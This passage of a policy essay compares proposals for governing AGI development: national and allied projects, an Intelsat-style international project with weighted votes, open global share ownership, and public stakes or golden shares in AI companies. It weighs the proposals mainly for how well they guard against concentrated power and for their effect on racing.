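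These rules are weak because the project would lose nothing by breaking them. A company that stops selling its best model loses customers to a rival, but a government monopoly that stopped sharing would have no rival. The people it cut off would have only weaker AI to help them resist.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest rules for a world with several projects. One rule could require a central body to approve the training of any significantly more capable system. Others could require the leading developer to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell its rivals the weights (the numbers that make up the model) of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one.

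These sales would make it harder for any company, careful or not, to gain lasting control. That is good for anyone who mainly fears concentrated power, but less good for anyone who wants a careful developer to build a lead and use it to work on safety, because rivals would never be far behind.

### Whether a company or a state could more easily rule the world

Power would be most concentrated if AGI led quickly to superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) examines a scenario in which the first project's governing board decides whom its systems obey. The systems then become capable enough to run almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a competitor. The board would in effect be a world government, because for a time it could decide what happened to everyone and nobody could force it to give up that power,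 though it might choose to.

Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely candidate to reach this position, because its own government starts out with far more force. The government can watch the company and take it over when it becomes too powerful. No higher authority can do that to a national project, although other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment. A group of countries that together had the whole chip industry would be even harder to threaten.

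Forethought still tentatively favours a project led by several democratic governments over leaving AGI with companies. A company's board isn't designed to exercise political power, and a chief executive could outwit it or start ignoring it once the AI obeyed him. Forethought also expects the state to step in anyway. If it did so at the last minute, a single government would end up running a project it had set up in haste.

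The claim that a company is less likely to end up ruling the world depends on the state being strong enough to take over the company. The takeover would be an improvement only if the state were also restrained enough not to misuse what it took. Cotra gives a reason to doubt that the state would be strong enough, since the police and the army might by then depend on the company's products. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to doubt that the state would be restrained enough.

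Forethought would restrict membership to democracies, partly because it doubts the United States would give up enough power for anything more inclusive. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% agreed.

A more debatable reason is that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while then including the rest of humanity multiplies it by much less. This is a fair argument for preferring a coalition to a dictator, but billions of people would still have no vote, and they could object, as they could to a single company, that nobody had asked them.

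### A partnership of allies

The most modest way to share a national project is to let allies help pay for it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a plan for a public-private partnership led by the United States. It would develop roughly as follows:

1. The governments agree to buy the next generation of advanced chips before it exists.
2. With private partners, they build one large computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train a frontier model on it.
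3. If that works, they do the same with each new generation of chips.
4. Chip makers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. Companies then have to join it or work with older chips.
5. The partnership offers adversaries information and inspections to show that it isn't preparing to attack them.

Companies would never be banned outright from frontier training, but at the fourth step they could lose the means to do it. Licensed companies and public agencies in the member countries could sell access to the finished models, much as power stations run on fuel from an enrichment plant.

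Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a national one on seven properties. The partnership comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding harmful rivalry and resistance to misuse. He thinks a national project would be the most secure, while private projects are the most feasible because they already exist. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, and a big enough disadvantage in feasibility would outweigh the partnership's advantages.

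His best argument is that a partnership would make it hard for one national leader to secretly decide to use advanced AI against a foreign government. Foreign governments may fear such a decision, but in a partnership the leader would have to persuade allies and companies without the plan getting out. These partners would also want evidence about safety before paying for the next stage. By contrast, the Manhattan Project's leaders hid its budget from Congress and even the vice president.

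The main objection is that the allies would have very little power. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult its partners, who could complain or leave. Leaving is a serious threat while the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, but it would be much less serious once the project had a model that could help the United States manage without them. Britain helped build the atomic bomb, and Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with it in 1946. An ally that wants influence over AGI should probably insist on formal rights before it contributes anything.

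The argument about cost has weakened. Belfield expected training to become so expensive that only governments or a few of the largest companies could afford it, but Anthropic's record stock market debut suggests that lack of money won't soon force the leading companies into a partnership.

Belfield also expects tight security to slow research and drive some people away. Protection against a foreign state might require vetting the staff's finances and families, banning personal phones and making staff work in rooms without windows. A company that adopted such measures alone would fall behind, whereas a partnership could impose them on everyone working at the frontier in its member countries. Belfield thinks the risk of theft rules out Chinese membership, so the partnership would still have to worry about China. He accepts that China would object to the partnership, as it objects to the present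 controls on chips.

### An international project with weighted votes

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, would give the other countries votes. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he models the project on Intelsat, a consortium that governments set up in 1964 to build a satellite network, where votes were roughly proportional to investment. The founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips.

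The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that complied with the rules, whether or not they joined. Later members and private investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

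Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it is trained to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill regards American control of ordinary decisions as a concession needed to get the United States to join.

The protection on major decisions is weaker than it looks. If companies bought all of the 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise from 52% to about 68%, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone. The other founders could still block a decision, since six of the nine would have to agree. But MacAskill's draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, not the founders' agreement. This omission is easy to correct.

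He also proposes physical checks. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock a model unless six founders agreed. These measures would be harder to ignore than a vote. But they would work best before anyone used a model, because it has to be unlocked to run, and someone might then copy it.

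MacAskill tries to avoid one fault of the American plans for atomic energy by giving countries outside the project a reason to cooperate. If they stopped training models above a certain size, they would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI. He would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

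China might not find the offer very attractive. The project would divide half of the reserved 10% equally among complying countries and half by population. If every country complied, China would get a little under 1% of the equity. It could buy more by joining, but the United States would still make most of the decisions. China already has strong developers, so it would be giving up a lot in return.

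The project would also speed up AI at first. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down when the danger is greatest. He would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for more control over how it arrives. The coalition would be making the same bargain as the careful developer, and it works only if the coalition does slow down.

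MacAskill tentatively supports the plan but worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions, concentrated power and how unusual the arrangement would be. He admits that the threats other countries might use to win American agreement, such as withholding chip-making machines, are far from likely today, but he thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The members that controlled the AGI by then would be in a very strong position to choose those arrangements.

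### Shares for anyone who can buy them

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, would rather improve the existing system. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies build AGI and that people, funds and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, could still regulate the companies and even halt the development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to seize the companies.

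Bostrom thinks property law may be more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. Powerful people who own shares will also want to protect the company from seizure, and a rival country that can share in the profits has a little less reason to race. He doesn't claim this would be enough to stop China from developing its own AI.

He also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project. An American project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone owns the same amount to nearly 1 if one person owns everything. Bostrom calculates that ownership of an American project would have a worldwide Gini coefficient of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

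This comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with a thousand. Anthropic now partly resembles his model, since its shares trade publicly and Gulf funds own some of them. But its founders hold just over half the votes with about a tenth of the stock, so the Gini coefficient for control must be very close to 1. Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but founders have little reason to give up their votes.

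Bostrom suggests several ways to make it difficult for a government to seize a company. The company could keep data centres and legal rights in different countries. Foreign governments could hold digital keys, so that the American data centres would stop working unless enough of those governments kept sending a signal. But these measures would protect a company from a justified takeover as well as an unjustified one. Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a state project to become a world government because its own government can take it over, and Bostrom wants to make such a takeover as hard as possible.

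Whether that is wise depends on whether the company or the government is more likely to abuse its power. Bostrom would let the government keep its power to stop the company, which matters more for safety than the power to confiscate it. But the politicians who had to use that power might own shares in the company. Bostrom counts this as an advantage because it gives them a reason to oppose confiscation, though it would also give them a reason to oppose a long pause.

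Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. If there are several, he notes, one that declines to develop a harmful product may leave the profit to another, so replaceability remains a problem. To have only one, the host government would have to suppress the competitors or help the chosen company buy them. That would give the frontrunner room to be cautious, but also far more power. Owning shares in both sides of a race protects an investor if one side loses, but everyone is still exposed to the risk of an accident.

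### Public stakes

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed making the public half-owner of the largest AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-off 50% tax on their stock, according to Common Dreams. They would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund. The tax would apply to any company with AI sales of at least $200 million a year, and Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth around $7 trillion, according to Newsday. That is about $20,000 for each American. Large companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations, Quartz (2026) reports.

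Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, explains that a sovereign wealth fund normally invests a state's surplus revenue, and warns that one for AI would involve many hard choices. Norway's fund, the usual model, holds small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. Sanders's fund would hold a half stake in each of a few American companies, so its managers could hardly avoid choosing between the fund's interests and the public's.

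Sanders wants the shares to come with votes and board seats, and eventually payments to citizens, according to Fortune (2026). The votes could affect the race, because a fund that owned half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would gain little if one of them beat the others. It would have almost no enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, and their model predicts more care when enmity is low. The fund might also be able to use its votes to slow all three at once.

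But whoever controlled the fund would then have power over several leading developers at once. If the Trump administration had been able to vote half of Anthropic's shares in February, it could have tried to replace the directors instead of threatening the company over its limits on surveillance and weapons. A fund with voting rights would therefore need protection from the president as well as from the companies. Half the stock might not carry half the votes, however, since companies like Anthropic have several classes of shares.

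President Trump has also proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the White House had not said how large the stakes would be or how it would use them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a wealth fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to finance Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Altman has called for a public wealth vehicle to spread the gains from AI, and Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a basic income, according to Quartz. These ideas are mostly about who gets the money. People who lost their jobs to AI might need it badly, but a payment doesn't give them a say in whether a company shortens a safety test.

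### Why a stake without votes may change little

The United States bought about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar stake in a frontier developer would entitle the public to some of the profits but leave the company's managers free to race other developers.

Owning a stake in AI developers could make the government less willing to slow them down. Suppose the government owned a non-voting 10% stake in Anthropic. At the company's valuation of $1.5 trillion, the stake would be worth $150 billion. If a new government safety rule delayed the next model and the share price fell by 5% as a result, the government would lose $7.5 billion on paper. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it had to both promote and regulate the nuclear industry.

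An owner as large as the public has reasons to be patient, because it would suffer from a catastrophe as well as from a fall in the share price. But without votes, it couldn't act on those reasons as a shareholder. It would have to pass a law, and it could do that without owning any shares.

Full nationalisation would give the government all the votes, but Belfield considers it very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them without paying would provoke fierce legal and political resistance. The American government also has little recent experience of running anything similar. Buying only Anthropic, as Daalder suggested, would cost less but leave the other companies racing.

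A government can also gain control without owning much. In 2025 the Trump administration let a Japanese company buy U.S. Steel on condition that the president received a "golden share", which lets him veto decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. The government paid nothing for the share, yet it gained more influence over U.S. Steel's conduct than it had over Intel's through billions of dollars of stock. A golden share in a frontier developer could let a president stop a dangerous training run within a day. Unless the share's terms carefully limited the grounds for a veto, the president could also use it to punish the developer for refusing to help him watch his opponents.
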